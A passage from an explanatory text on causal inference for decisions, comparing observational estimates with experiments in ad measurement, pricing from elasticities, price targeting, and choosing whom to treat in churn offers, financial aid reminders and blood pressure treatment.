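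To correct for this, the researchers used each user's age, interests, activity and past dealings with the advertiser, along with Facebook's own forecast of whether the ad would succeed. Neural networks predicted who would see the ad and who would buy. The researchers used both predictions in double machine learning. They also used the predicted chance of seeing the ad, called the propensity score, for a form of matching that compares people within narrow bands of that score. The errors in the table are median absolute differences from the true lift, in percentage points.

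| Outcome | Median true lift | Median error, double machine learning | Median error, matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 28% | 115 points | 128 points |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 19% | 107 points | 152 points |
| Final steps, such as buying | 6% | 62 points | 56 points |

The matching errors come from the working paper *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), where the corresponding errors for double machine learning were 115, 103 and 57 points. Noise in the experiments explains little of these errors, since the standard error of the true lift was around 5 points or less in about three-quarters of the comparisons.

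The errors would have changed advertisers' decisions. In the working paper, the median lift for final steps was 5% in the experiments and 24% in the double machine learning estimates. An advertiser who needed a 10% lift to cover a campaign's cost would have kept paying for many campaigns that lost money.

Double machine learning came closer to the truth than a plain comparison in about four cases out of five, and removed at least half of the bias in more than half of them. Both methods also did better on campaigns aimed at new customers than on those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, though the errors remained large. Gordon and colleagues think these errors come mostly from gaps in the data. Each auction depends on rival bids and on forecasts that Facebook updates continuously, and the company does not store all of this. Doing so would mean recording hundreds of data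 points per auction, for probably billions of auctions a day.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The same researchers have since taken a different approach, using experiments as training data. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, revised April 2026), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer trained a random forest on 2,226 results from Meta's advertising experiments, with each result as one case. The forest predicts how many extra sales or other actions a campaign caused per dollar, and Meta can apply it to campaigns that had no control group.

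The inputs include facts known only after a campaign ends, such as how many people bought within seven days of clicking the ad. Advertisers often treat these "last-click" sales as the effect of the ad, but on average the sales exceeded it by a third. An analyst estimating an effect from one campaign's records should not adjust for clicks, because the ad causes them. The model can use clicks here because the experiments have already identified the effects, and it only has to learn which campaigns tend to have large ones. Forecasting is therefore appropriate as long as the new campaigns resemble those in the experiments.

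On campaigns outside the training data, the predictions explained 88% of the variation in effects per dollar, compared with 19% for raw last-click sales. If an advertiser continued only campaigns above a set level of performance, the predictions would lead to a different decision from the experiment in 8% to 12% of cases, versus 12% to 20% for last-click sales. Accuracy fell for less familiar campaigns, from 87% for new campaigns by advertisers in the training data to 72% for campaigns by advertisers outside it. Predicting travel companies' results from other industries' experiments lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, and predicting across years lowered it by 21.

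The approach also needs many experiments. With 50 experiments in the training data, the predictions explained only 37% of the variation, and with 400 they explained 72%. Few governments have run 50 comparable trials of job training, so the approach is mainly an option for companies that run experiments all the time.

### When estimates from records have matched experiments

Among the training samples, the estimates matched the experimental results only with the CPS men in the smaller sample and with the women. The experimental effect for the women was $821 in the reconstructed data, and the ten methods gave between $775 and $1,229 with the full PSID group. In both cases, most or all of the methods failed a placebo test. For the women, the test outcome was the number of children they had in 1975, and some methods implied that the programme had reduced it by about 0.7. An analyst without the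 experiment would therefore have had good reason to doubt the estimates, even though they were right.

The extra year of earnings history does not seem to explain the match for the men. When Imbens and Xu left 1974 earnings and employment out of the adjustment, the estimates with the full CPS group were still positive, between about $700 and $1,400, compared with $1,794 in the experiment. The match probably depends on which men are in the smaller sample, and Imbens and Xu describe the combination of this sample and the CPS as an outlier.

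Good overlap and flexible models were not enough in the cases that failed. Facebook had thousands of features and hundreds of experiments to search for a pattern of success, and the training estimates agreed with one another but had the wrong sign. In each failed case, people or software chose who was treated using information missing from the records. The lottery study is the most credible of those without an experimental control group because the researchers knew how the winners had been chosen.

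An official evaluating a past course will therefore often find the most useful evidence in the office that ran it, including the eligibility rules, caseworkers' notes, and whether there were more applicants than places. If caseworkers filled places using a score that the office kept, adjusting for that score may be enough to remove the selection bias. If they relied on interviews and left no notes, the official should expect a bias of unknown size. In an oversubscribed course, the applicants who missed out are a better comparison group than people from a national survey, because they also wanted to join. If the office drew lots for the places, the official can compare the applicants who won a place with those who didn't, as in a randomized experiment.

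## Setting a price

To set a price, a manager needs to know the unit cost as well as the estimated elasticity, because a price rise loses some sales but increases the margin on the rest.

### From an elasticity to a price

Let c be the unit cost and e the size of the elasticity, so that e = 2 means an elasticity of −2. If the elasticity is the same at every price, sales at price p are A × p^(−e), where A sets the scale, and profit is

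(p − c) × A × p^(−e).

At the best price, a tiny increase leaves profit unchanged, so the derivative is zero:

A × p^(−e) − e × (p − c) × A × p^(−e−1) = 0.

Dividing by A × p^(−e−1) gives p = e × (p − c), and therefore

p = c × e / (e − 1).

Under the markup rule, the best price is €20 when the unit cost is €10 and the true elasticity is −2. Suppose the shop sells 100 packs at that price and makes a profit of €1,000.

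Suppose the analyst estimates −3, as happened with the retailer that discounted when unrecorded demand was strong. The rule then gives a price of €15. Starting from the 100 packs sold at €20, the analyst expects to sell 237 packs at the new price and make a profit of €1,185. The shop actually sells 178 and makes €889, which is 11% less than before.

A biased estimate of −1 is worse. Predicted profit is then A × (1 − 10/p), which rises with every price increase, so no finite price maximises it. The same holds for any estimate between −1 and 0. The manager has to choose an arbitrary price ceiling, and the shop would make €750 with a ceiling of €40 and €360 with one of €100.

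| Estimated elasticity (the truth is −2) | Recommended price | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25 | €50.00 | 36% |
| −1.5 | €30.00 | 11% |
| −1.8 | €22.50 | 1.2% |
| −2.2 | €18.33 | 0.8% |
| −2.5 | €16.67 | 4% |
| −3 | €15.00 | 11% |
| −4 | €13.33 | 25% |

The share of profit lost in this table is (1 − 2/k)², where k is the size of the estimate. Small errors reduce profit very little because profit changes slowly near its peak. When errors are large, underestimates lose more profit than overestimates of the same size. An estimate that is too small by 0.75 loses 36% of profit, while one that is too large by 0.75 loses about 7%. A valid confidence interval can also leave a wide range of prices. If the 95% interval for the elasticity runs from −2.6 to −1.4, the rule gives prices from €16.25 to €35.

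### When a confounded forecast still gives a good price

The strongest argument for pricing from an ordinary forecast is that profit changes little near the best price, so a shop with a wrong demand curve can still pick a price that earns nearly as much as the best one. If recorded sales were 30% too high at every price, for example, forecast profit would also be 30% too high and would still peak at the right price.

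Bertsimas and Kallus turned this idea into bounds on the profit that a seller can lose by using the average of past demand at each price. In the part of their proof that deals with linear demand, they assume that the confounding error at any price is at most a fixed share, γ, of what the seller would sell if it charged only its unit cost. Suppose true sales are 200 − 10 × m, where m is the margin over a cost of €10. The shop would sell 200 packs at cost and 100 packs at €20, which is again the best price, with a profit of €1,000. The worst case under their assumption can be worked out in three steps:

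1. The forecast understates sales by at most 200γ packs. The highest profit that the analyst sees in it is therefore at least the maximum of m × (200 − 200γ − 10m), which is 1,000 × (1 − γ)².
2. At the margin the analyst picks, the forecast overstates sales by at most 200γ packs. True profit there is at least 1,000 × (1 − γ)² − 200γ × m.
3. True profit is also m × (200 − 10m). Putting the two together, m must lie between 10 × (1 − √γ)² and 10 × (1 + √γ)², and the share of profit lost is at most (2√γ + γ)².

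| Largest confounding error | Range of prices the analyst might pick | Largest possible loss | Loss if the error grows steadily with price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 packs (γ = 1%) | €18.10 to €22.10 | 4.4% | 0.01% |
| 10 packs (γ = 5%) | €16.03 to €24.97 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 20 packs (γ = 10%) | €14.68 to €27.32 | 54% | 1.6% |

In the last column, the forecast is too low by the full error at a price of €10 and too high by the full error at €30, where true sales reach zero. Errors in this direction are expected when a seller charges more in busy periods. They cost the seller far less than the worst case, which requires the error to jump upwards at one particular price, so real losses will often be closer to the last column. But the guarantee weakens quickly as γ grows, and above a γ of about 17% it no longer rules out losing everything. The hotel's forecast was wrong by 20 rooms in a market where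 free rooms would attract 135 guests a night, a γ of about 15%. Even if the error were no larger at other prices, the guarantee would allow a loss of 84%.

*Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2025) makes a related argument about decisions that depend on a threshold. Suppose the shop with a true elasticity of −2 is considering raising its price from €16 to €20. Its margin would grow from €6 to €10, so the rise increases profit if sales fall by less than 40%, which means an elasticity weaker than about −2.3. A confounded estimate of −1.5 is wrong but gives the right decision, while a small, unbiased experiment whose estimate has a standard error of 1 would recommend the rise only about 61% of the time. The argument depends on the direction of the bias, because a confounded estimate of −3 would give the wrong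 decision.

Bertsimas and Kallus also tested whether the predictive approach loses profit in practice, using data from the online car lender whose interest rates they had argued were unconfounded given its records. They developed a hypothesis test of whether a price maximizes true average profit, and used it to check whether the rates recommended by the predictive approach differed detectably from the best rates. They conclude that predictive approaches can generally be powerful in practice, with some limitations.

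Passing such a test does not show that a price is the best one. Suppose the recommended rate earned $190 per applicant and the best rate earned $200, with a standard error of $8 on the difference. The test would not reject the recommended rate, even though it earns 5% less profit. The lender also had thousands of applicants, and its managers had already set rates using much of the relevant credit information. A seller whose prices follow demand closely, like the hotel, has less reason to expect the same result.

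### Scanner data and random prices in the same shops

The most direct way to check elasticities estimated from sales records is to compare them with estimates from randomly changed prices. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, made this comparison at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. From July 2019 to March 2020, the chain and a pricing company randomly changed the prices of 409 products, including cheese, pasta, sweets and tissues, in 82 stores. Each change was usually 20% or less. The chain kept its usual pricing in 34 stores in another market. The researchers estimated each product's elasticity before and during the experiment, leaving out 2020 because of the pandemic, and averaged over products.

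| | 34 stores with ordinary prices throughout | 82 stores with random prices during the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | −1.63 | −2.05 |
| During the experiment | −1.97 | −0.34 |

Elasticities estimated from ordinary prices imply that a 10% price rise cuts sales by about 17%, while those estimated from random prices imply a fall of about 3%. The gap appeared in all nine product categories, though it was small for tissues.

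Bray and colleagues then tried the usual corrections. Marking which weeks had a promotion cut the gap from 2.05 to 0.89. Comparing only the weeks just before and after each price change did not close it, and neither did controlling for the prices of other products in the category. Neither the product's price in the chain's distant stores nor its price a week earlier worked as an instrument. Wholesale prices were usable for only 35 of the 409 products, because shelf prices did not follow them closely enough for the rest. Most of these instruments gave elasticities more negative than −1, as the markup rule implies for a profitable shop. An analyst would have found these results reassuring and might have discarded a valid instrument that gave −0.34.

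The researchers are not sure why the ordinary prices give misleading results. The chain may have cut prices just before periods when shoppers become more sensitive to price, or moved discounted products to eye level, a change that scanner data do not record. In the second case, the analyst would mistake some of the effect of shelf position for an effect of price.

Other economists have questioned the experimental figure instead. In 2026 The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, released two reviews under the paper's softened new title, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. Lars Roemheld calculates that with an elasticity of −0.34, a chain could raise prices by 20%, lose about 7% of its sales volume and collect about 12% more revenue. Net profit margins in the grocery trade would rise from 2–3% to perhaps 13–15%,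 which no large chain comes close to. Roemheld suggests that store staff may not have applied the more extreme prices, that shoppers may not have noticed price changes that had no promotional sign, or that products whose prices were cut may have sold out.

The second, anonymous reviewer argues that the gap may not be bias, because the experiment moved prices to levels where the true elasticity could be different. Bray and colleagues had partly tested this by estimating separate elasticities for random prices above and below the old price, and for small and large changes. Every group showed the same gap. They also cite a similar result from a 1994 experiment by Hoch, Drèze and Purk, which held the prices of whole categories for more than forty weeks and found an elasticity of about −0.33, compared with −1.06 from ordinary prices.

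Some of the gap probably arises because the ordinary records group promotions with changes to the regular price. In those records, 93% of price changes were temporary promotions, which often came with a sign or an advertisement. A manager planning next month's advertised offer needs to know the combined effect of the discount and the advertising. But an estimate of −2 that came mostly from promotions would mislead a manager who plans to change the regular price by 5% without advertising it. That manager needs a figure closer to the experimental one.

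Even when prices are set at random, fitting the wrong kind of demand curve can lead to bad pricing. Economists often estimate demand with a logit model, in which each shopper picks the product with the highest score, and the score depends on price, other characteristics and chance. In the model's simplest form, a product with a small market share has an elasticity close to α × p, where α is one number for the whole market. Putting e = α × p into the markup rule gives p = c + 1/α. If α is 0.5 per euro, the shop should add €2 to the cost of every toothpaste, cheap or expensive. This uniform markup follows from the model's formula, whatever the sales records contain.

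*Price Elasticities in Logit Demand Models* (Goldszmidt, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that more elaborate logit models, which let price sensitivity vary between shoppers, usually have a similar problem. The elasticity is approximately a quadratic function of the product's own price, and the recommended markups tend to be high for both cheap and expensive products. The researchers compared such models with an experiment in which a national US retailer randomised toothpaste prices in more than 4,000 stores. The models, including more flexible versions, could not match the experiment's estimates, apparently because shoppers responded very differently to price changes on similarly priced products.

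### Different prices for different customers

The markup rule gives a separate price for each group of customers whose elasticity is known. Suppose two groups each buy 50 packs at €20, and their elasticities are −1.5 and −3. The best single price is about €17.50, which earns a profit of €1,018. Charging the first group €30 and the second €15 raises profit by 12%, to €1,137. If the analyst mixes up the groups and charges the first €15 and the second €30, profit is €681, a third less than with the single price.

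Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021), in *Optimal Price Targeting*, found a similar spread in supermarket records of household mayonnaise purchases. They used many kinds of model to choose a price for each household, and compared the estimated profits with those from giving every household the same coupon. Profits from the machine learning models ranged from 30.7% lower to 14.9% higher, depending on the method and the data used. Profits from hierarchical choice models, which estimate each household's tastes using data from other households as well as its own, were between 13% and 16.7% higher.

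Knowing a household's past purchases was much more valuable than knowing its demographics. Several machine learning models that had only demographic information did worse than the blanket coupon. The correlation between a model's accuracy in forecasting purchases and the profit it produced was close to zero.

Smith and colleagues could not estimate these profits from each model's own demand curve, because that would evaluate the model using its own predictions. They used only the shopping trips on which the household happened to face the price that the model recommended, and gave a trip more weight if that price was rare. For example, an invented shop has data on 1,000 past visits and sells a product that costs it €1. It charged €2 on a random quarter of the visits and €3 on the rest. The policy being tested charges loyal households €3 and occasional ones €2.

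| Household | Recommended price | Visits at that price | Purchases | Profit on them | Weight | Weighted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal (400 visits) | €3 | 300 | 60 | €120 | 1/0.75 | €160 |
| Occasional (600 visits) | €2 | 150 | 30 | €30 | 1/0.25 | €120 |

The estimated profit is (160 + 120) / 1,000 = €0.28 a visit. If loyal households bought 25 times on their 100 visits at €2, charging everybody €2 would earn (25 + 30) / 0.25 / 1,000 = €0.22 a visit, so the policy looks 27% better. This comparison uses no demand model, but it does need unconfoundedness and overlap. Smith and colleagues had only ordinary supermarket prices, so they had to assume that prices were as good as random after accounting for rivals' prices and advertising. Given what happened with the Midwestern chain, that assumption is a real weakness.

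The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra avoided it with two experiments. According to Smith and colleagues, Dubé and Misra used a first experiment with random prices to estimate how price sensitivity varied with many customer characteristics. They then ran a second experiment to compare the resulting personalised prices with a single price for everyone. Few sellers can do this freely, especially now that several American states and cities restrict prices based on personal data.

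### What one product's elasticity leaves out

When a shop raises the price of one coffee, some of the buyers who stop buying it switch to another coffee in the shop. If a share D of them switch and the shop earns a margin of M on the other coffee, it recovers D × M on average for each lost sale. The markup rule still works with c + D × M in place of c. With a cost of €10, an elasticity of −2, D = 0.3 and M = €5, the effective cost is €11.50 and the best price rises from €20 to €23.

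The adjustment goes the other way when losing one sale means losing others. If the store also loses €4 of profit on the rest of the basket each time a shopper leaves over the price, the effective cost falls to €6 and the best price to €12. Bray and colleagues think something like this explains why a grocer would charge so little that demand is inelastic. A low price on pasta sauce brings people into the store, and a high price may keep them away for years.

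By the same algebra, a price p is the best one only if the shop loses p/e − (p − c) of other profit with each lost sale. For a €3 jar with a gross margin of 25%, typical of a grocery chain, an elasticity of −0.34 requires about €8 of other profit per lost jar, or about €32 of other shopping at the same margin. An elasticity of −1.97 requires only about €0.77. The €8 figure is hard to believe unless a fair number of the lost sales come from customers who leave the shop altogether, which is another reason to suspect that −0.34 understates the long-run response.

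**Competitors' replies.** Most elasticity estimates hold rivals' prices fixed. Suppose a shop's elasticity is −2 on that basis, and a 1% rise in the rival's price increases the shop's sales by 0.8%. If the rival copies half of any price change, the shop's effective elasticity is −2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −1.6, and its best price is about €26.70 instead of €20. A test in a few stores for a few weeks rarely provokes a reply, so it measures the elasticity of −2. If the rival does not follow when the shop raises its price everywhere, €26.70 is too high.

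**Stockpiling.** Suppose a 10% discount for one week raises sales from 100 packs to 140, and 15 of the extra packs would have sold in the following weeks anyway. The one-week elasticity is about −3.2. Excluding those 15 packs, it is about −2.1, and the recommended price rises from about €14.60 to €18.90. The −2.1 elasticity is the relevant one for a price that stays in place. At the Midwestern chain, the response to a change in the regular price also weakened over the following 15 weeks, but stockpiling did not explain the gap with the experiment, which remained after the researchers accounted for promotions in each of the previous eight weeks.

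**Limited stock.** A seat on a plane costs the airline little to fill, but selling it today may mean turning away someone who would pay more next week. If the airline has a 60% chance of later selling the seat for €300, it gives up €180 on average by selling it now. Kumar and colleagues use this opportunity cost as the cost of the seat when they set a fare. A separate system calculates it from the remaining seats, the time to departure and forecasts of later demand. With an elasticity of −2, the markup rule gives a fare of €360 for this seat, and €60 on an emptier flight where the opportunity cost is €30.

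Limited stock also distorts the elasticity estimate, because sellers record sales rather than demand. Suppose 160 people want a seat at €100 and 40 want one at €200, an elasticity of −2, but the plane has only 100 seats. The airline sells 100 and 40, so the recorded elasticity is about −1.3 and customers look less sensitive to price than they are. If cheap products sold out during the grocery experiment, as Roemheld suspects, this would have pushed that estimate towards zero too. Repeatedly re-forecasting later demand from past bookings can also drive fares down.

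**Prices never tried.** Suppose a shop has charged only €12 and €14, and sold 278 packs at the first price and 204 at the second. A curve with a constant elasticity of −2 fits both points, and so does a straight line. If each pack costs the shop €10, profit is highest at €20 on the curve and at about €14.80 on the line. If the line is right, the shop will sell nothing at €20. If the curve is right, charging €14.80 gives up about 13% of the profit. The shop cannot tell from its records which is right, because it has no sales at the prices where the two differ. Kumar and colleagues warn that complex forecasting models generally cannot make reasonable predictions outside the range of past prices, and suggest that simple curves based on economic theory may be safer.

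Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation*, tested how well one such method predicts the effects of reward levels left out of its data. For a week in August 2021, a large social media platform offered a random 12.3% of its users either one of four cash rewards for making new videos or no reward. The researchers assumed a particular shape for the response to the size of the reward, and used a neural network to estimate how steep that response was from each user's characteristics. They then hid one reward level at a time and predicted its effect from the others. The average error was 2.25% of the true effect, compared with 7% to 44% for other methods.

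A reward is a kind of price, but these results support pricing less strongly than they seem to. When the researchers looked for the best reward among levels that nobody had received, they had no real outcomes to compare with, so they treated the predictions of a second neural network, fitted to the same experiment, as the truth. The predictions are also only as good as the assumed shape of the response, and predicting a hidden level between two tested ones is easier than predicting one beyond them all. A retailer that has tested at least four prices can hide the highest and check the prediction for it, which is closer to what the retailer plans to do.

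### Testing a recommended price

A seller can find out most of this before changing every price. Take the shop that charges €16, sells about 156 packs a week per store and makes €938. Its analyst recommends €20.

1. Calculate the break-even point. The shop comes out ahead if sales fall by less than 40%. If even the most pessimistic credible elasticity gives a smaller fall, the test can be short. If the elasticities from different methods lie on both sides, the test has to be large enough to tell them apart.
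2. Look for the recommended price in the records. If some stores have charged about €20 for reasons unrelated to demand, the weighted calculation used for the mayonnaise gives a first estimate of profit at no cost. If no store has, choose a price closer to €16 for the first test.
3. Assign prices to stores and weeks at random, and include a price on the far side of the recommendation, such as €24. With only €16 and €20, the shop would learn which is better and not whether it should go further.
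4. Record profit on the whole category and, if possible, on the whole basket. This counts the buyers who switch to another brand, and the ones who leave.
5. Check the prices that customers actually paid. Roemheld notes that technical failures and staff who find a price outrageous often stop experimental prices from reaching the till, and a price that never changed will look as if it had no effect.

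Whether the test is worth running depends on its size. If the true elasticity is −2, the shop would make €1,000 a week per store at €20, a gain of €62. If weekly profit varies by about 20% from one store-week to the next, 200 store-weeks at each price would give a standard error of about €19 for the difference, and the gain would be clear. With only 20 store-weeks at each price, the standard error would be about €61, and the test would usually miss the gain. Adding stores helps more than adding weeks, because a store's good or bad weeks tend to come in a row.

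A seller who plans to try several pricing rules should randomise the prices themselves. If every store gets a random price from a short list, the seller can later estimate the profit of any rule that uses prices on the list, including rules devised after the test began. Assigning half the stores to the old rule and half to a new one would evaluate only those two rules. Smith and colleagues credit the marketing researcher Duncan Simester and co-authors with stressing this advantage of randomising prices.

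Some sellers cannot randomise this way. Kumar and colleagues point out that airline passengers who see different fares for the same request may search again until they get the lower one. Changing the fare for a whole departure at a time, on randomly chosen dates, would avoid this but give far fewer comparisons.

A test of a few weeks cannot show how rivals will respond or how many customers will leave for good. The shop can adopt €20 in most stores and keep a random group of stores at €16 for another six months. If the difference in profit between the two groups shrinks over that time, customers are still adjusting, and the shop can lower the price before more of them leave.

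## Choosing whom to treat

Organisations often lack the resources to help everyone, so they must choose who gets a discount, a place on a course or a call from a nurse. They can use risk targeting, which means helping the people with the worst predicted outcomes, or effect targeting, which means helping the people whose outcomes the help is likely to improve most.

Suppose a phone company has three groups of 1,000 customers and can afford 1,000 retention offers, which are discounts meant to stop people from leaving.

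| Group | Leave without an offer | Leave with an offer | Customers saved by 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 20 |
| B | 50% | 40% | 100 |
| C | 20% | 23% | −30 |

Risk targeting sends every offer to group A and saves 20 customers. Effect targeting sends them to group B and saves 100. Sending the same number of offers to customers chosen at random from all 3,000 would save 30 on average, so risk targeting does worse than random selection here, even though its predictions are perfectly accurate. Sending an offer to every customer would save only a net 90, because the offers drive away 30 people in group C.

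A risk model estimates E[Y(0) | X = x], the average outcome without the offer among customers with characteristics x. Effect targeting needs the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect among those customers:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Both rules choose the same people if the benefit rises with risk. For example, if an offer cut everyone's risk by a tenth, it would lower the risk by 8 points in group A, 5 in B and 2 in C, so the company should start with A. The company cannot tell from past records of customers who got no offers whether the benefit rises with risk.

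### Offers to customers who might leave

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested the usual practice of sending offers to the customers most likely to leave, using two field experiments with more than 14,000 customers in total. A North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal notice for a random group of members. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted a random group of customers an offer of extra credit for topping up their accounts. Ascarza then used a type of random forest to estimate how much each offer changed the chance of leaving for different kinds of customer.

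Customers' risk of leaving had little relation to how they responded. In a *Harvard Business Review* article (2021), Ascarza explains that the time since a phone customer was last active predicted the risk of leaving but not the response to the offer. Customers who used the most data responded most. At the membership organisation, the gift made people who had visited in the past year more likely to renew, but it made those who had not visited for a long time less likely to, perhaps because it reminded them how little they used their membership.

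The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award* reports that effect targeting reduced the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than risk targeting did. Ascarza's article gives 5% and 8%. Neither company ran a new campaign to confirm this. *Ascarza's “Retention Futility”* (Grewal, 2019) describes the comparisons as simulations using the experimental data. Simulation is a sound way to compare targeting rules, but it does not show whether the same customers would respond to next year's offer.

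Harmful offers like the one to group C also occur in practice. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an experiment with 64,147 customers of a South American phone company. The company called 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend a plan with a higher monthly fee that would have saved them money given their past use. Over the next three months, 10.0% of these customers left, compared with 6.4% of those it did not call, so the company lost about 1,900 more customers than it would have without the calls. The researchers think the calls disturbed people who had been staying out of habit and drew attention to how much they had been overspending.

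### Reminders about financial aid

American students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural science non-profit ideas42 tested whether reminders would help community college students file by a priority deadline of 30 June. A random group of students got extra texts and emails that encouraged them to make a plan and commit to it. The others got only the college's usual emails.

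| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 25,167 | 40,638 |
| Share sent the extra reminders | 50% | 86% |
| Filed on time without them | 37% | 38% |
| Filed on time with them | 43% | 50% |
| Gain, in percentage points (standard error) | 6.4 (0.6) | 12.1 (0.7) |

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) used causal forests, which group students with similar estimated effects, to find out who responded most to the reminders. Most estimated effects were between 0 and 15 points for 2017 and between 5 and 20 points for 2018, and there was no sign that the reminders put anyone off. The forests exaggerated the differences between students, so when two students' estimates differed by 10 points, their true effects differed by only about 6 to 8 points on average. Students who had dropped out during the year responded less than those still enrolled.

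Athey and colleagues then estimated how many students would have filed on time in 2017 if the university had reminded only half of them. They used the 2017 trial because it had a large control group.

| Which half gets the reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to file | Less than a third |
| Random students | Half |
| Students with the largest effects according to the causal forest | 68% (95% interval 60% to 77%) |
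| Students with the largest effects according to a simpler model based on their predicted chance of filing | About 75% (67% to 84%) |

The best rule put students with a moderate chance of filing first and those with the lowest chance last. Reminding the students most likely to file also worked well, and did better than the causal forest when the budget covered a large share of students. Starting with the students least likely to file would have been worse than choosing at random, though an official with only past records might well have done so because those students seemed to need the most help.

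The simpler model behind the best rule has two parts. A random forest, trained on the control group, predicts each student's chance of filing without a reminder. A logistic regression then assumes that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to every student's log odds of filing. The gain in percentage points still differs between students. With an illustrative β of 0.3, it is:

| Chance of filing without a reminder | 5% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
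|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the reminder, in points | 1.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

A text reminder does little for students who have given up on college or who would have filed anyway, and the model predicts small gains for both the least and the most likely filers. Yet reminders worked when they went first to the most likely filers, but not when they went first to the least likely. A plausible reason is that only 37% of students filed without reminders, so many more of them were very unlikely to file than very likely to.

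Targeting was not worth much here, because reminders are cheap and did no harm. If the university had reminded all 25,167 students in 2017, about 1,600 more would have filed on time. Reminding only the half ranked highest would have saved the cost of some texts but lost about 400 of those on-time filings. A ranking would be more useful for something expensive, such as an hour with an adviser. The university would need a new experiment to produce that ranking, since the students who benefit from advising might not be the ones who benefit from reminders.

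### When a risk model targets better

Treatment effects are harder to estimate than risks, so targeting the people with the largest estimated effects can pick the wrong ones. Suppose customers in group A have a 30% risk of leaving and an offer lowers it by 3 points, while customers in group B have a 10% risk and the offer lowers it by 1 point. The company tests the offer on 500 customers from each group, giving it to half of them. The difference between the two effects is 2 points, but the standard error of the estimated difference is 4.8 points, so the company will pick the wrong group about 34% of the time. The difference in risk is 20 points with a standard error of 3.5, so ranking the groups by estimated risk will almost never put them in the wrong order. With 1,000 offers, targeting by risk saves 30 customers and targeting by estimated effect saves about 23 on average. To pick the right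 group 95% of the time from the estimated effects, the company would have to test the offer on about 7,800 customers in each group.

A wrong estimate does no harm if it still leads to the right decision, as with the shop's choice between €16 and €20. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) therefore recommend judging a rule by its regret, which is the average outcome under the best possible decisions minus the average outcome under the rule's decisions.

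Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), in *Causal Classification*, also compared targeting by estimated effect with targeting by predicted outcome, using data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown an ad to a random 85% of about 14 million users. One decision tree estimated the ad's effect on each user's chance of buying. Another, trained only on the 15% who had not seen the ad, predicted who would buy without it. On held-out users, the second tree chose whom to show the ad to at least as well as the first at every budget. The same characteristics predicted both buying and responding to the ad, and buying was much easier to predict. The paper concludes that in some applications a firm might make good decisions without any data on how people behave when treated.

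The Criteo result is weaker evidence against effect targeting than it looks. A single tree is a crude way to estimate effects, and a causal forest might have done better. The rule that worked for Criteo also started with the people most likely to buy, whereas risk targeting starts with the people whose outcomes look worst. The equivalent rule for financial aid was to start with the students most likely to file. Without an experiment, choosing whether to start with the best or worst predicted outcomes is a guess.

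Fernández-Loría and Provost give three conditions under which predicted outcomes can replace estimated effects: outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate, and the firm uses the predictions only to rank people. They accept that outcome models have done badly in customer retention, where some offers drive people away. A company that ranks its customers by risk also cannot tell from the ranking how many to treat, because it does not know whether the offer is worth its cost for the thousandth customer, or even for the first. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) argues that estimating effects also helps to rule out treatments that do not work.

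Another approach is to train a model to choose the action directly, without predicting an outcome or an effect. *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues, 2020) tested this at Spotify, where the goal was to build playlists that people would listen to for longer. Models trained to choose the action did better than models trained to estimate effects accurately, even with more than half a billion observations.

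The simpler model for financial aid combines accurate predictions of filing with an effect estimated from the experiment. Its weakness is that it assumes a reminder adds the same amount to everyone's log odds of filing. Athey and colleagues therefore also built a hybrid that includes the causal forest's estimates and learns from the data how much weight to give them. In simulations, the simpler model did best when effects varied little beyond what the chance of filing explained, and the causal forest did best when they varied a great deal. The hybrid was close to the best model in both cases. Halving the number of students favoured the simpler model.

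### Patients at high risk and patients who benefit

Doctors usually give preventive treatment to the patients at highest risk. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach*, compared this practice with treating the patients who seemed likely to benefit. Their data came from two trials that randomised 10,672 people to a systolic blood pressure target of below 120 or below 140 mmHg. They used a causal forest to estimate how much the stricter target would lower each person's three-year risk of cardiovascular disease.

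| Who gets the stricter target | Average fall in risk | People treated to prevent one case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with systolic pressure of 130 or more (high-risk approach) | 1.65 points (95% interval 0.36 to 2.84) | About 61 |
| Everyone with an estimated benefit above zero (high-benefit approach) | 9.36 points (8.33 to 10.44) | About 11 |

The risk reductions come from *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025), a review of this research. According to a statement from UCLA, a substantial number of people without high blood pressure benefited from lowering their blood pressure, and a rule based on risk would have left them out.

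The 9.36-point estimate warrants caution. In one of the two trials, the stricter target cut cardiovascular risk by about 25% on average. At that rate, a group would need a starting risk of about 37% to gain 9.36 points, which would be surprising in people whom the high-risk approach misses. The gain may be real if some patients respond far better than average, but it could also be partly noise, because selecting people with large estimates tends to select people whose estimates are too large. The researchers say that the approach needs validation. It also differs from treating the patients with the best prognosis, a practice that can do harm.

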